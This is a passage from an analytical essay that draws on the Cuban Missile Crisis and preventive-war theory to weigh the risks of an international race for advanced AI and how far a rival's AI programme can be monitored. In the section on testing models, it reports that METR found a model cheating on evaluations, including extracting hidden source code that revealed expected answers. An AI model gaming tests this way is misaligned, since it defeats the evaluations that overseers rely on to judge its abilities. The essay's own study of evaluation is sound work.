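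Accounts differ on how much the Americans knew about the tactical warheads. The National Security Archive says US planners discounted the possibility of such warheads even after they saw the Luna launchers. Coleman argues that Kennedy and his advisers knew about the launchers from 26 October, recognised that they could be nuclear, and later accepted them as a tolerable risk. But he finds no evidence that anyone knew for certain the warheads were there. Garthoff, whom Coleman quotes, thought that if Washington had known of about a hundred such warheads, doubts about whether all of them had gone would have "seriously plagued" the settlement. So the removal looked complete partly because the Americans did not know how much they had left unchecked.

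### The missiles in Turkey

Kennedy kept his secret promise to withdraw the Jupiter missiles from Turkey almost on schedule, though with some difficulty. The National Security Archive (2023) describes the Jupiters as obsolete and vulnerable. The United States also removed the Jupiters in Italy to make the withdrawal from Turkey less conspicuous. It told both allies that it was modernising NATO's nuclear forces by replacing 45 Jupiters with submarines carrying Polaris missiles. Turkey's generals were reluctant, so Washington offered more military aid, early delivery of fighter-bombers and a visit by a Polaris submarine to the port of Izmir. On 25 April 1963 McNamara told Kennedy in a handwritten note that the last Jupiter in Turkey "came down yesterday".

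American officials worked hard to stop anyone connecting the two withdrawals. The State Department warned its embassies against a "fallacious comparison" with Cuba. According to The Nation's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up*, Kennedy told former president Harry Truman that he had rejected the Turkish trade. In 1989 Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter, admitted that he had edited Robert Kennedy's memoir to conceal the explicit deal. The secret also misled people inside the government. A Pentagon study of the crisis was written without knowledge of the exchange and, as National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @60* (2022) notes, drew the wrong conclusions.

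This omission is serious for an analogy because someone who knows only the public version will conclude that Khrushchev gave way to a firm stand and a promise not to invade, and may expect a rival to give up its AI on similar terms. It is hard to say how much the Jupiters influenced Khrushchev, but he had demanded their removal, and Kennedy thought a trade was better than attacking Cuba.

### What an air strike could have achieved

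Force might not have produced a more complete result. Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962) records that on 21 October General Walter Sweeney of the Air Force outlined a plan of about 350 sorties against the missile launchers and the defences around them. He was certain the strike would be "successful", but thought it unlikely to destroy every known missile even in the best conditions. Taylor said, "The best we can offer you is to destroy 90% of the known missiles." General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, gave his colleagues the same figure for known targets that day, according to the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 21*.

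The word "known" matters because officials believed that Cuba held about 48 missiles but had located only about 30. Destroying 90 percent of those 30 would have left three of them and the eighteen others, or 21 out of 48. Even if Cuba had only 42 missiles, as the Soviets counted, fifteen would have survived.

Taylor had promised much less than a nine-in-ten chance of destroying all the missiles, though a reader could take the "90 per cent probability" in McCone's account, in CIA's *Memorandum of Meeting with the President, Attorney General, Secretary McNamara, General Taylor*, to mean that. If each of 30 missiles has an independent 90 percent chance of being hit, the chance of hitting all 30 is 0.9^30, or about 4 percent.

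The CIA thought that crews could fire between eight and twelve missiles at two and a half to four hours' notice, including a final countdown of 20 to 40 minutes. The first wave of bombers in an air strike would have given them 10 minutes' warning and the second wave 40, so a crew that survived the first attack and had its missile ready might have launched before the second arrived. Taylor, Sweeney and McNamara told Kennedy that further strikes would have to follow and would inevitably lead to an invasion. The invading troops would then have faced the short-range nuclear weapons.

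The missiles were at eight or nine known sites close to American air bases, and the air force had photographs of the sites. If commanders still could not promise to destroy the missiles, a president should be wary of anyone who promises to eliminate a rival's AI programme in a single strike.

### Giving up a location

Khrushchev's retreat was humiliating and damaged his alliance with Castro, but he lost comparatively little militarily. The Soviets had sent 162 nuclear warheads to Cuba, including those that stayed aboard ships and submarines. That was about 5 percent of a stockpile that the Federation of American Scientists' *Cuban Missile Crisis* puts at about 3,350. All the warheads and missiles went back to the Soviet Union. The Soviets also kept the factories that made the missiles and the engineers who could design better ones, and they went on to build up their forces at home.

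The SS-4s threatened Washington only because they were deployed forward. They could reach it from Cuba but not from the Soviet Union, so moving them home removed that threat without anyone having to destroy them. The withdrawal was also visible, because the missiles had to cross an ocean that the US Navy was patrolling. Kennedy's concession in Turkey was similar. He gave up launch sites near the Soviet border but kept, or even improved, his ability to hit the same targets by sending submarines.

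Removing the threat from a rival's AI would be harder. A government could move an advanced model from a data centre in an allied country to one at home, as Khrushchev withdrew the missiles from Cuba, but its adversary would be no safer, because distance does little to limit software that can operate over a network. The rival would have to give up the capability itself. It might have to delete every copy of the model's weights and surrender or dismantle enough computing hardware that its researchers could not soon train a replacement, all in a way that outsiders could check.

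Giving up the capacity to build decisive AI would be a far larger sacrifice than shipping missiles home, particularly if the same hardware supported the rival's civilian economy. Kennedy never asked Khrushchev for an equivalent concession, which would have meant scrapping the missiles, closing the factories and somehow keeping Soviet engineers from starting again.

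## What theories of preventive war say about gradual and uncertain shifts in power

Kennedy only needed particular weapons moved, but a government alarmed by a rival's AI would fear the rival's growing power itself. Political scientists have studied when this fear leads to preventive war, in which a state that expects to decline fights now because it thinks it would do worse by waiting. Using simple models, they have worked out fairly exactly how large and fast a shift in power must be to cause war. Their results matter for AI because the shift may come in many small steps.

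### The commitment problem

A declining state's fear of facing a stronger rival later is a common explanation for preventive war, but Fearon (1995) pointed out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that it is incomplete. War destroys what both sides value, so there should be some settlement both would prefer to fighting. The rising state has good reason to offer one, since it does not want a war while it is still weak. It could make concessions now and promise more in the future.

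A rising state may promise not to use its future strength to demand better terms, but no authority stands above it and its rival to enforce that promise. The rival can foresee this and may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage. Fearon calls this a commitment problem and argues that it, rather than unequal growth as such, causes preventive war. If the rising state could bind itself to its promise, it could grow at any speed without provoking an attack.

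Decisive AI would be an extreme case, because nothing outside the state that held it could force that state to keep its earlier promises, even sincere ones.

### Powell's condition

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the shift must be. Two states divide a stream of benefits, period after period, and either can go to war to try to lock in a share. Let M₁ be what the rising state can secure by fighting, M₂ what the declining state can secure, B the value of the whole stream, and δ the weight that both give to the next period compared with this one. Bargaining breaks down if

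δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side measures how much the rising state's power grows within one period. The right side is the surplus from peace, meaning what there is to divide minus what the two states could secure by fighting. This surplus limits how much compensation a bargain can provide. If power shifts by more than the surplus in a single period, the rising state cannot credibly offer its rival enough to prevent war. In this model, the states fight even though both know exactly how strong they are and what is about to happen.

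The condition for preventive war has a simpler form. Suppose the rising state's chance of winning a war is about to increase by Δ, and war destroys a fraction d of what the two states are fighting over. If both care about the future nearly as much as the present, the declining state will fight when Δ(1 − d) > d, that is, when it would lose more by waiting than the war would destroy.

### One shift of 30 points or ten of 3

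Suppose the stakes are worth 100 points, a war would destroy 10 of them, and the declining state has a 60 percent chance of winning a war today. Its rival's chance of winning will rise by 30 percentage points, either all at once or in ten steps of 3.

| | One shift of 30 points | First of ten shifts of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Declining state's chance of winning today | 60% | 60% |
| Its chance after the shift | 30% | 57% |
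| Value to it of fighting today | 54 | 54 |
| Value to it of a bargain after the shift | 37 | 61.3 |

If the declining state fights today, it can expect 60 percent of the 90 points that would survive the war, or 54. After the large shift, the rising state would win 70 percent of the time, so it could expect 63 points from a war and would accept nothing less in a bargain. That would leave the declining state 37 of the original 100 points, so it does better by fighting now. After a small shift, the rising state could insist on only 38.7 points, and the declining state would keep 61.3. The large shift reduces what the declining state can keep in a bargain by 27 points and the small one reduces it by 2.7, while war would destroy 10 points in either case.

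A leader who treats each small step as the last will therefore never fight. After the tenth step the declining state is down to 37 points, the same as after the large shift. A war would now bring it only 27, so it accepts the loss. No single step was large enough to justify an attack, so salami tactics can work, and they would be a problem for any red line on AI. To Washington, at least, the missiles in Cuba were closer to the single large shift, because Khrushchev tried to install the whole force within a few months.

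How much a war would destroy matters as much as the size of the shift. If war would destroy a tenth of what the two sides are fighting over, any shift above about 11 points justifies fighting. If it would destroy a quarter, the threshold rises to 33 points, and even the large shift is too small. If it would destroy half, no shift is large enough, and a nuclear war would probably destroy far more than half. If an attack would destroy only 2 percent, a single 3-point step would justify it.

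That last figure comes from Powell's model, in which a war settles the matter for good by eliminating one of the two states. Sabotage that only delays a rival's AI would achieve much less, and the saboteur might have to spend resources on it again and again. The figure is therefore a weaker argument for sabotage than it may seem, even if each attempt takes few resources.

### What changes if leaders see the whole series coming

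Leaders may expect each small shift in power to be followed by others, and small shifts can still lead to war if leaders consider their combined effect. Powell's condition does not rule this out, because it compares one period with the next and is sufficient for war but not necessary. Whether leaders consider the combined effect depends largely on how fast the shifts come.

Suppose the ten steps come a year apart and leaders discount the future at 5 percent a year. The rising state can then persuade its rival not to fight by conceding about 81 of the 100 points every year for a decade. The declining state will do as well as it would by fighting, even though it knows it will get only 37 points a year afterwards. The rising state will do better than it would in a war.

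Now suppose all ten steps happen within one year. Even if the rising state concedes everything during that year, the declining state then faces bad terms indefinitely. At the same discount rate, its best possible outcome from not fighting averages about 40 points a year, compared with 54 from fighting, so it fights even though no step is larger than before. The tenfold speed-up in research that Hendrycks and colleagues describe would have this effect if each advance turned into power immediately.

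The timing of the attack weakens the comparison with Cuba, where American leaders had photographs of the missile sites. In the one-year case, the declining state should fight at the start, when war could preserve the most power. After six of the ten steps, too little of the shift remains to justify a war. So the leaders with the best reason to attack would be acting on a forecast, before most of the advance had happened and while there was little visible evidence of it.

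A rising state that can choose its own pace may avoid war altogether. Powell describes a later model by Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that adds to its holder's power, so each concession makes the next demand harder to refuse. As long as small concessions produce only small changes in power, the stronger side demands each time the most its rival will give up without fighting, and there is no war. War does occur if some piece of territory, such as a mountain pass, causes a large enough jump in power. When war destroys a fixed share d of the stakes, Powell finds that the jump has to reach d/(1 − d), the same 11 points as in the example.

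A government that wanted to reassure its rivals could in principle slow its AI programme like this. But it would have to control the pace, which might be difficult if private companies were doing the work or if each advance were speeding up the next. It would also need to know where the jumps were, because if some threshold in AI research had the same effect as the mountain pass, the government might cross it unintentionally.

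Powell adds that even when the balance of power is steady, a state may go to war because it decides that eliminating a rival would cost less than arming heavily to deter it indefinitely. In 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, President Dwight Eisenhower worried in a letter to his secretary of state that the expense of permanent readiness might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship. A long AI race could create similar pressure even if no single advance were alarming.

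Powell's basic model also treats each state as a single actor. He relaxes this assumption by imagining a ruling faction that is more likely to stay in power if it fights and wins. Such a faction may choose war even though the country as a whole would prefer the available bargain. For AI, this means a leader's position at home could matter as much as the size of the rival's lead.

### Acting on evidence that may be wrong

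Real governments do not know how fast a rival is rising. Fearon's other main explanation for war is that leaders have private information about their own strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) combines this explanation with shifting power. They note that most large, rapid shifts come from a state's decision to invest in weapons, not from economic growth. If rivals can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from making it, and peace prevails. If they cannot, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as a *fait accompli*. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive proof.

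Khrushchev's secret shipments to Cuba fit the second case closely. MAIM depends on the first case, with sabotage in place of war. But the peaceful result requires a believable threat as well as good visibility. A rival that doubts anyone would attack a nuclear-armed country over a data centre has less reason to hold back, even if others can see what it is doing.

An imperfect warning can fall far short of proof. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is secretly making the 30-point leap, and that intelligence agencies would raise an alarm in 80 percent of the cases where it is and 10 percent of the cases where it is not. In 1,000 such situations, the rival would be making the leap in 50, and the agencies would catch 40 of those. They would also raise 95 false alarms in the other 950. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30 percent, would be right.

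A 30 percent chance that the rival is making the leap is not quite enough to justify war in the earlier example. If the declining state waits, it will end up with a bargain worth 37 points if the rival is making the leap and 64 if it is not. Waiting is therefore worth about 56 on average, slightly more than the 54 from fighting. The declining state should attack only if it is at least 37 percent sure that the rival is making the leap.

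But the margin is thin. A leader who began with a suspicion of 7 percent instead of 5 would be almost 38 percent sure after the same alarm, and would attack. So would a leader who began at 5 percent but thought an attack would destroy only 5 points, because that leader would need to be only about 18 percent sure. In that second case, the declining state would be acting rationally, in the model's terms, on an alarm that is wrong seven times in ten. This is a numerical example of Debs and Monteiro's attack without conclusive evidence.

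Reducing false alarms would help more than improving detection. If the agencies caught every secret leap but still raised false alarms 10 percent of the time, an alarm would be right only about 34 percent of the time. If they kept detection at 80 percent and cut false alarms to 2 percent, an alarm would be right 68 percent of the time. The photographs of October 1962 were valuable because, once analysts had measured a missile, there was hardly any chance that it was something else. Before then, false alarms had been common, and the earlier reports from Cuba in the CIA's files were all false.

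A second alarm would raise the probability to 77 percent if it were independent of the first, but agencies often cannot be sure that it is. Two reports about a rival's AI laboratory might have a single origin, like the two convoy sightings in Cuba.

The alarm example also assumes that the rates stay fixed. A rival that knew what set off the alarms would try to avoid triggering them, lowering the 80 percent rate, or might claim a breakthrough it had not made, raising the 10 percent rate. The example also treats the rival's intentions as known, whereas *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that doesn't know whether its rival's goals conflict with its own. The declining state can respond with limited containment. A hostile rival then gains less by feigning friendship, so friendly gestures reveal more about the rival's goals. In this model, even if the shift in power is large, preventive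 war is rational only when the declining state knows that the rival's goals are incompatible with its own.

### How likely is a preventive war over AI?

The most direct application of these ideas to AI is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025). They consider what might happen if rapid progress continued towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. Their main variables, as quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, are the expected shift in power, the effectiveness and cost of the available preventive strategies, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems.

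These variables correspond well to the models. The shift is Powell's Δ and the cost is his d. He leaves out effectiveness by assuming that a war settles everything. The inevitability of conflict is the question of intentions in the hedging model, though Burdette and Demelash define it broadly enough to include fear that the rival will make excessive demands once it is stronger.

According to theories of preventive war, the danger is greatest when leaders expect explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be fast and the first mover's lead to last. Slow adoption would reduce the risk because a state that was behind could hope to catch up. Powell's condition concerns power that a state can use in a war, and a highly capable model in a laboratory does not immediately give a country a stronger army.

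Burdette and Demelash analyse three scenarios of preventive action and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They think war is more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one. Their conclusion is a judgement based on a framework and a few scenarios, since there have been no AGI races from which to calculate a rate. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* starts from the same theory by Fearon but is more pessimistic. It claims that private information and, above all, commitment problems create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. The two conclusions are compatible if "low" means a few percent, because that would still be a significant risk of war between nuclear powers.

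The comparison between preserving a monopoly and preventing one is more useful. The models suggest some reasons why a state might be more willing to attack to preserve its own AGI monopoly than to prevent a rival's. A state that already has AGI knows that the technology works, so it is less likely to attack over a false alarm about what a second AGI could do. If AGI has made it stronger, it may also suffer fewer losses if it attacks. A state that is behind would have to attack a stronger rival over a capability that the rival might never develop.

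In 1962 the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union and was resisting an attempt to narrow the gap. The analogy usually concerns a government trying to stop a rival from pulling ahead in AI. Burdette and Demelash judge that such a government is less likely to go to war than one defending a lead, as Kennedy's was. It would also lack the military superiority that helped Kennedy.

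They also recommend making attacks harder. If AGI depends on very large facilities, a state can disperse its data centres, harden them and build spares. In the model, this makes an attack less effective and raises its cost. It would also make it harder to restrain a rival through sabotage, which MAIM relies on.

### Whether the danger lies in the facts, in beliefs or in the long wait

Most of this reasoning assumes that advanced AI would shift military power enormously. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, contains conflicting views on whether it would and on where the danger comes from.

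Fearon, who analysed the commitment problem thirty years earlier, argues in a chapter that AI will not end mutual vulnerability to nuclear attack. A state hoping to disarm a nuclear rival would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at nearly the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right without a rehearsal. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or choose its movements at random. Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a bomb, such as smuggling a small one into a city in advance.

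Fearon expects nuclear weapons to keep protecting states that are far weaker than their rivals. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7 percent of the population of the United States, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. He compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side that cares more may bid higher by running a greater risk of nuclear war. A rival with better AI might win territory at the margins, but it could not safely try to capture a nuclear-armed state's capital.

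In Powell's terms, Fearon argues that the shift in power over vital interests would be small and the cost of war enormous. If he is right about both, a preventive war over AI would be a mistake however fast the technology moved. He worries more that AI will help small groups make biological and chemical weapons or spread distrust through a society.

His argument is strongest for arsenals already well protected and for the long run. He concedes that AI might weaken a state's deterrent before the state had adapted, and that the two sides' fear of each other could then become dangerous in an intense crisis. Submarines and hardened command systems take years to build, so AI could advance faster than the countermeasures for a while, even if they would eventually work.

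According to the editors' summary in Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers expect AI to do, whether or not they are right. A government might attack because it feared that its rival was about to manage a disarming strike, even if such a strike was technically impossible.

The alarm example supports him, since a small difference in initial suspicion reversed the decision. Clark concludes from Burdette and Demelash's findings that officials who persuade their leaders that AI will transform the world may make an attack more likely, but that keeping leaders ignorant is hardly a sensible alternative. Belief in powerful AI is not enough by itself to cause an attack, however. A president might be convinced that a rival is months from superintelligence and still hold back because he is equally convinced that bombing its data centres would start a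 nuclear war. The beliefs about the resilience of nuclear forces that Fearon wants leaders to hold would also restrain them, so his chapter partly answers Mueller's problem.

Mueller describes three ways a state can avert an attack on its AI programme: denial (protecting its facilities), punishment (threatening to retaliate) and reassurance (offering its rival something better than attacking, such as shared technology). Threats of retaliation are weaker against covert sabotage, which may be hard to trace. A later paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whatever course the technology takes. That advice would be sound whether or not the feared capability turned out to be real.

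Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger lies in the period before AGI, when nobody is sure what anyone else has. The longer this period lasts, she argues, the more chances governments have to misjudge a rival. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She recommends moving quickly, and openly enough that governments can follow each other's progress through published evaluations, model disclosures and the amount of computing that developers use. She also hopes AGI could help leaders by simulating how a crisis might unfold.

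The theory supports only part of this. Debs and Monteiro's result supports transparency, because a state cannot present its rival with a *fait accompli* if the rival can see the investment. But a commitment problem is harder to solve when power shifts quickly. In the example, the two governments could reach a bargain when the ten steps took a decade but not when they took a year, although both could see everything. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argues in the same volume that speed is also a danger in itself, since it encourages companies and states to cut corners on safety and security. He predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, whereas Kreps allowed 15 to 30 years for full AGI. If Brundage is closer to being right, the ambiguous period will be short but the shift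 could be abrupt.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure to strike especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they cannot tell how large or near the danger is. The Cuban crisis offers some support for the second possibility, since Washington confronted Khrushchev only after photographs had confirmed that the missiles were in Cuba.

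However, Khrushchev sent the missiles because he thought he could hide them, and he would have had little reason to try if Washington could have watched every shipment from the start. A state can be deterred from attempting an advance if its rival would see it early, but leaders who discover a rival's advance late have a reason to confront it. The openness that Kreps assumes would therefore do the most good well before anyone was close to decisive AI, and it does not require the fast race she recommends.

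## What outsiders can observe of a rival's AI programme

A government can see part of a rival's AI programme even if the rival is not open about it. Companies train and run advanced AI in data centres, buildings packed with specialised chips, and the largest of these use as much electricity as a small city. Researchers are good at working out how much computing a data centre can do by measuring the fans on its cooling equipment, much as analysts in 1962 worked out a missile's range from its length. But Kennedy could learn most of what he needed to know about a missile from its range, whereas computing capacity is only one of the things that determine what an AI can do.

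### From cooling fans to computing power

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, publishes estimates for individual sites and explains how it makes them in its *Methodology*. Its researchers find sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite pictures of freshly cleared land. They can tell an AI data centre from a warehouse by its rows of cooling units outside or on the roof, line of backup diesel generators and electrical substation. In the United States they can often check the pictures against building and air-quality permits.

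The chips turn their electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power the building can use. The researchers count the units, measure the fans, and estimate each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. Then they calculate:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the computers, and the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Dividing IT power by the power one chip needs, including its share of the surrounding equipment, gives the number of chips. Outsiders usually can't see which chips a site uses, so the researchers infer the type from what the owner is thought to have bought about three months earlier. They express the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's peak speed.

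Outsiders have been able to follow the construction of Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, builders began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. Part of the evidence was coloured blurs on the satellite image, which suggested that the fans were turning. For a second building, in May 2026, the evidence also included cars parked outside. By August three buildings were running, with about 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents.

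Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish account of the same research, describes two cross-checks on the estimate of power demand. Epoch's researchers estimated from the cooling equipment that the three buildings and a fourth nearing completion could draw 286 megawatts. The substation can supply 304 megawatts, 6 percent more than that estimate, and the backup generators can supply 230 megawatts, 20 percent less.

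In principle, the cooling estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Where Epoch AI could compare its estimates with another figure, they fell between 77 and 118 percent of it, although the researchers had tuned their model partly on those same comparisons. They think 80 percent of their power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, which for Horinger means about 120 to 240 megawatts. Their errors can be larger if they misidentify the equipment. They once put a Microsoft building in Wisconsin at an impossible 1.5 gigawatts because they mistook one kind of cooling unit for another.

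This is accurate enough for a government deciding whether to confront a rival, since its decision would hardly depend on whether a site drew 170 megawatts or 220. Outsiders also get a long warning. At Horinger, about twenty months passed between the first clearing of land and the first working building, whereas the builders in Cuba needed weeks. A rival trying to build the largest site in the world would be especially easy to notice. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger at 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, and finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months.

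However, Huawei was not trying to hide the Horinger site, where construction began after an official ceremony. Epoch's database covers about 45 percent of the world's AI computing, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent. Intelligence agencies presumably have more and better pictures, but they would be looking for a site whose owner might have studied how such sites are detected.

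### Counting the chips

Outsiders can also measure a rival's programme by its chips. The supply-side estimate in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips China has bought legally, smuggled, made at home or rented abroad. The total is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

Estimates of smuggled chips are much less certain than estimates of legal purchases. Legal purchases come to between 395,000 and 570,000 H100-equivalents, a fairly narrow range because the sellers are public companies that publish accounts. For smuggling, ChinaTalk relies on a study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which estimated that between 17,500 and 780,000 chips reached China illegally in 2024, about a 45-fold range.

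A colleague working separately for ChinaTalk also arrived at 2.8 million, starting from the amount of computing that Chinese AI services need. He calculated a minimum of about 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumed that China uses only 20 percent of its total stock at any moment. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on that assumption. The same method would give 5.6 million if the true share were 10 percent and 1.9 million if it were 30 percent.

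Some of these chips are outside China. In October 2026 the Russian outlet ServerNews reported, in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, on a study by the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank. The study estimates China's computing power at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, about 1 million of which Chinese companies use remotely through foreign cloud services. Satellite images of Inner Mongolia would not show this remote capacity. The cloud companies that own the chips are better placed to know about it, but only if they check who their customers are.

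### Why a building does not reveal a capability

Even a perfect count of a site's chips would not show what they are for. The same machines can train a new model, answer customers' questions or run research experiments, and they need cooling in each case. For example, TechNode (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia, to serve users and not, for now, to train models. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* describes a site that another Chinese company, Z.ai, will use for training. Both projects are on the scale of a gigawatt, and outsiders can tell their purposes apart only through the accounts of unnamed people familiar with the plans. DeepSeek could also decide to train models at its site without altering the building.

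Sometimes it isn't even clear who is using a site. The entries in Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* and Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* can be compared with the one for Horinger:

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt | Owner or user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, China | 170 MW | 81,000 | 476 | Huawei owns the chips |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab, China | 221 MW | 123,000 | 557 | "Possibly" ByteDance |
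| Google Omaha, United States | 237 MW | 199,000 | 840 | Google owns the chips; Google DeepMind as user is "speculative" |

The Omaha site uses only 7 percent more power than the VNET site but has an estimated 62 percent more computing capacity. The difference comes from the chips, which the researchers have mostly inferred rather than seen. They also cannot see how many racks are empty. For Horinger, they assumed that operators fill about 76 percent of the space, the reported average for the area. If the racks were full, the same buildings would have nearly a third more computing capacity.

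A promise to use a site only for customers would be weak reassurance. An intelligence recursion would require running thousands of copies of a finished AI, and a site built to serve customers can do that. A government could therefore switch such a site from chatbots to automated research without building anything a satellite could photograph.

Outsiders can just as easily make the opposite mistake. In AI Frontiers, Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud service. Large sites are now so common that they would set off many such false alarms. As the earlier calculation showed, a high rate of false alarms makes an alarm a poor reason to attack.

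### Better software leaves no mark on the ground

Developers also improve AI by finding better algorithms and better training data. Researchers usually measure this by how much less computing a developer needs each year to reach the same level of ability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses a reduction of about threefold a year, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues at Epoch and Google DeepMind estimated faster progress than earlier studies had, though their estimate was broadly consistent with those studies.

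Estimates of the pace of algorithmic progress are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay that gives its author's own views, collects published estimates whose error bars run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. The essay's best guess is 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50, though it says the guess might be different on another day. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher estimate. Researchers often don't know how much computing went into a model, and companies differ in the quality of their software. The second problem alone could have made one of the essay author's own earlier estimates nine times too high. All of these figures come from models that companies have released, so outsiders would have even less evidence about a hidden laboratory.

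The effect on monitoring is easy to calculate. Suppose a rival needs a 170-megawatt site today to train a model with some worrying ability. If the chips and the length of the training run stay the same, the site it needs will shrink as follows:

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Power needed after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 85 MW | 43 MW |
| 10 times | 17 MW | 1.7 MW |
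| 50 times | 3.4 MW | 0.07 MW |

Epoch's researchers say they may miss many sites below 100 megawatts. Even at the slowest of these rates, the site would fall below that size within a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise concludes that treaty inspectors who want to detect a given capability must monitor a growing share of the world's computing.

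Ranking AI models by the size of their training runs can mislead observers about which is better. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computing power than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests. On the scale that Ho and colleagues devised, the gap between the two models is about as large as a year of progress at the frontier.

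But the table describes a fixed level of ability, and a bid for decisive AI would presumably need to go beyond the existing frontier, where the computing used for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. The essay on software progress also describes evidence that some improvements work better at larger scale. In one set of experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. If that pattern holds, a developer confined to a small hidden site would miss part of the benefit. But the experiments were tiny by current standards, and applying their results to modern models means extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude.

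Another part of the measured gain comes from distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a larger one. Distillation can help a developer catch up, but it is less clearly a way to overtake everyone, because someone has to train the larger model first. Software progress therefore makes a rival hard to monitor when it is following, but perhaps somewhat less so when it is trying to lead.

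### Testing a model with the developer's help

If outsiders can learn little about an AI's ability from buildings, they could try to test the AI itself. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risks, which is more than any government could expect from a rival.

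METR's main measure is the 50 percent time horizon, the length of task, in the time it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depends on what one does with such cases:

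| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tests can measure |

METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other test results that OpenAI had supplied to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the published account. METR says their review did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

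That is a reasonable basis for judging a cooperative company, but it would be a weak one for an ultimatum. An intelligence agency would probably have to work without the developer's test results, or wonder whether they were genuine. There is also no settled rule for how to treat cheating. A model that breaks out of a programming test to find the answers has failed the test, but a rival government might regard its ability to break out as the threat.

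### Whether progress comes in steps or on a slope

A sudden jump in capability would at least give outsiders something definite to react to. The best available test of whether such jumps occur is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. Single benchmarks are poor guides to long trends because good models soon get nearly everything right. Ho and colleagues therefore assumed that each model has one level of capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, with

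score = σ(α(C − D))

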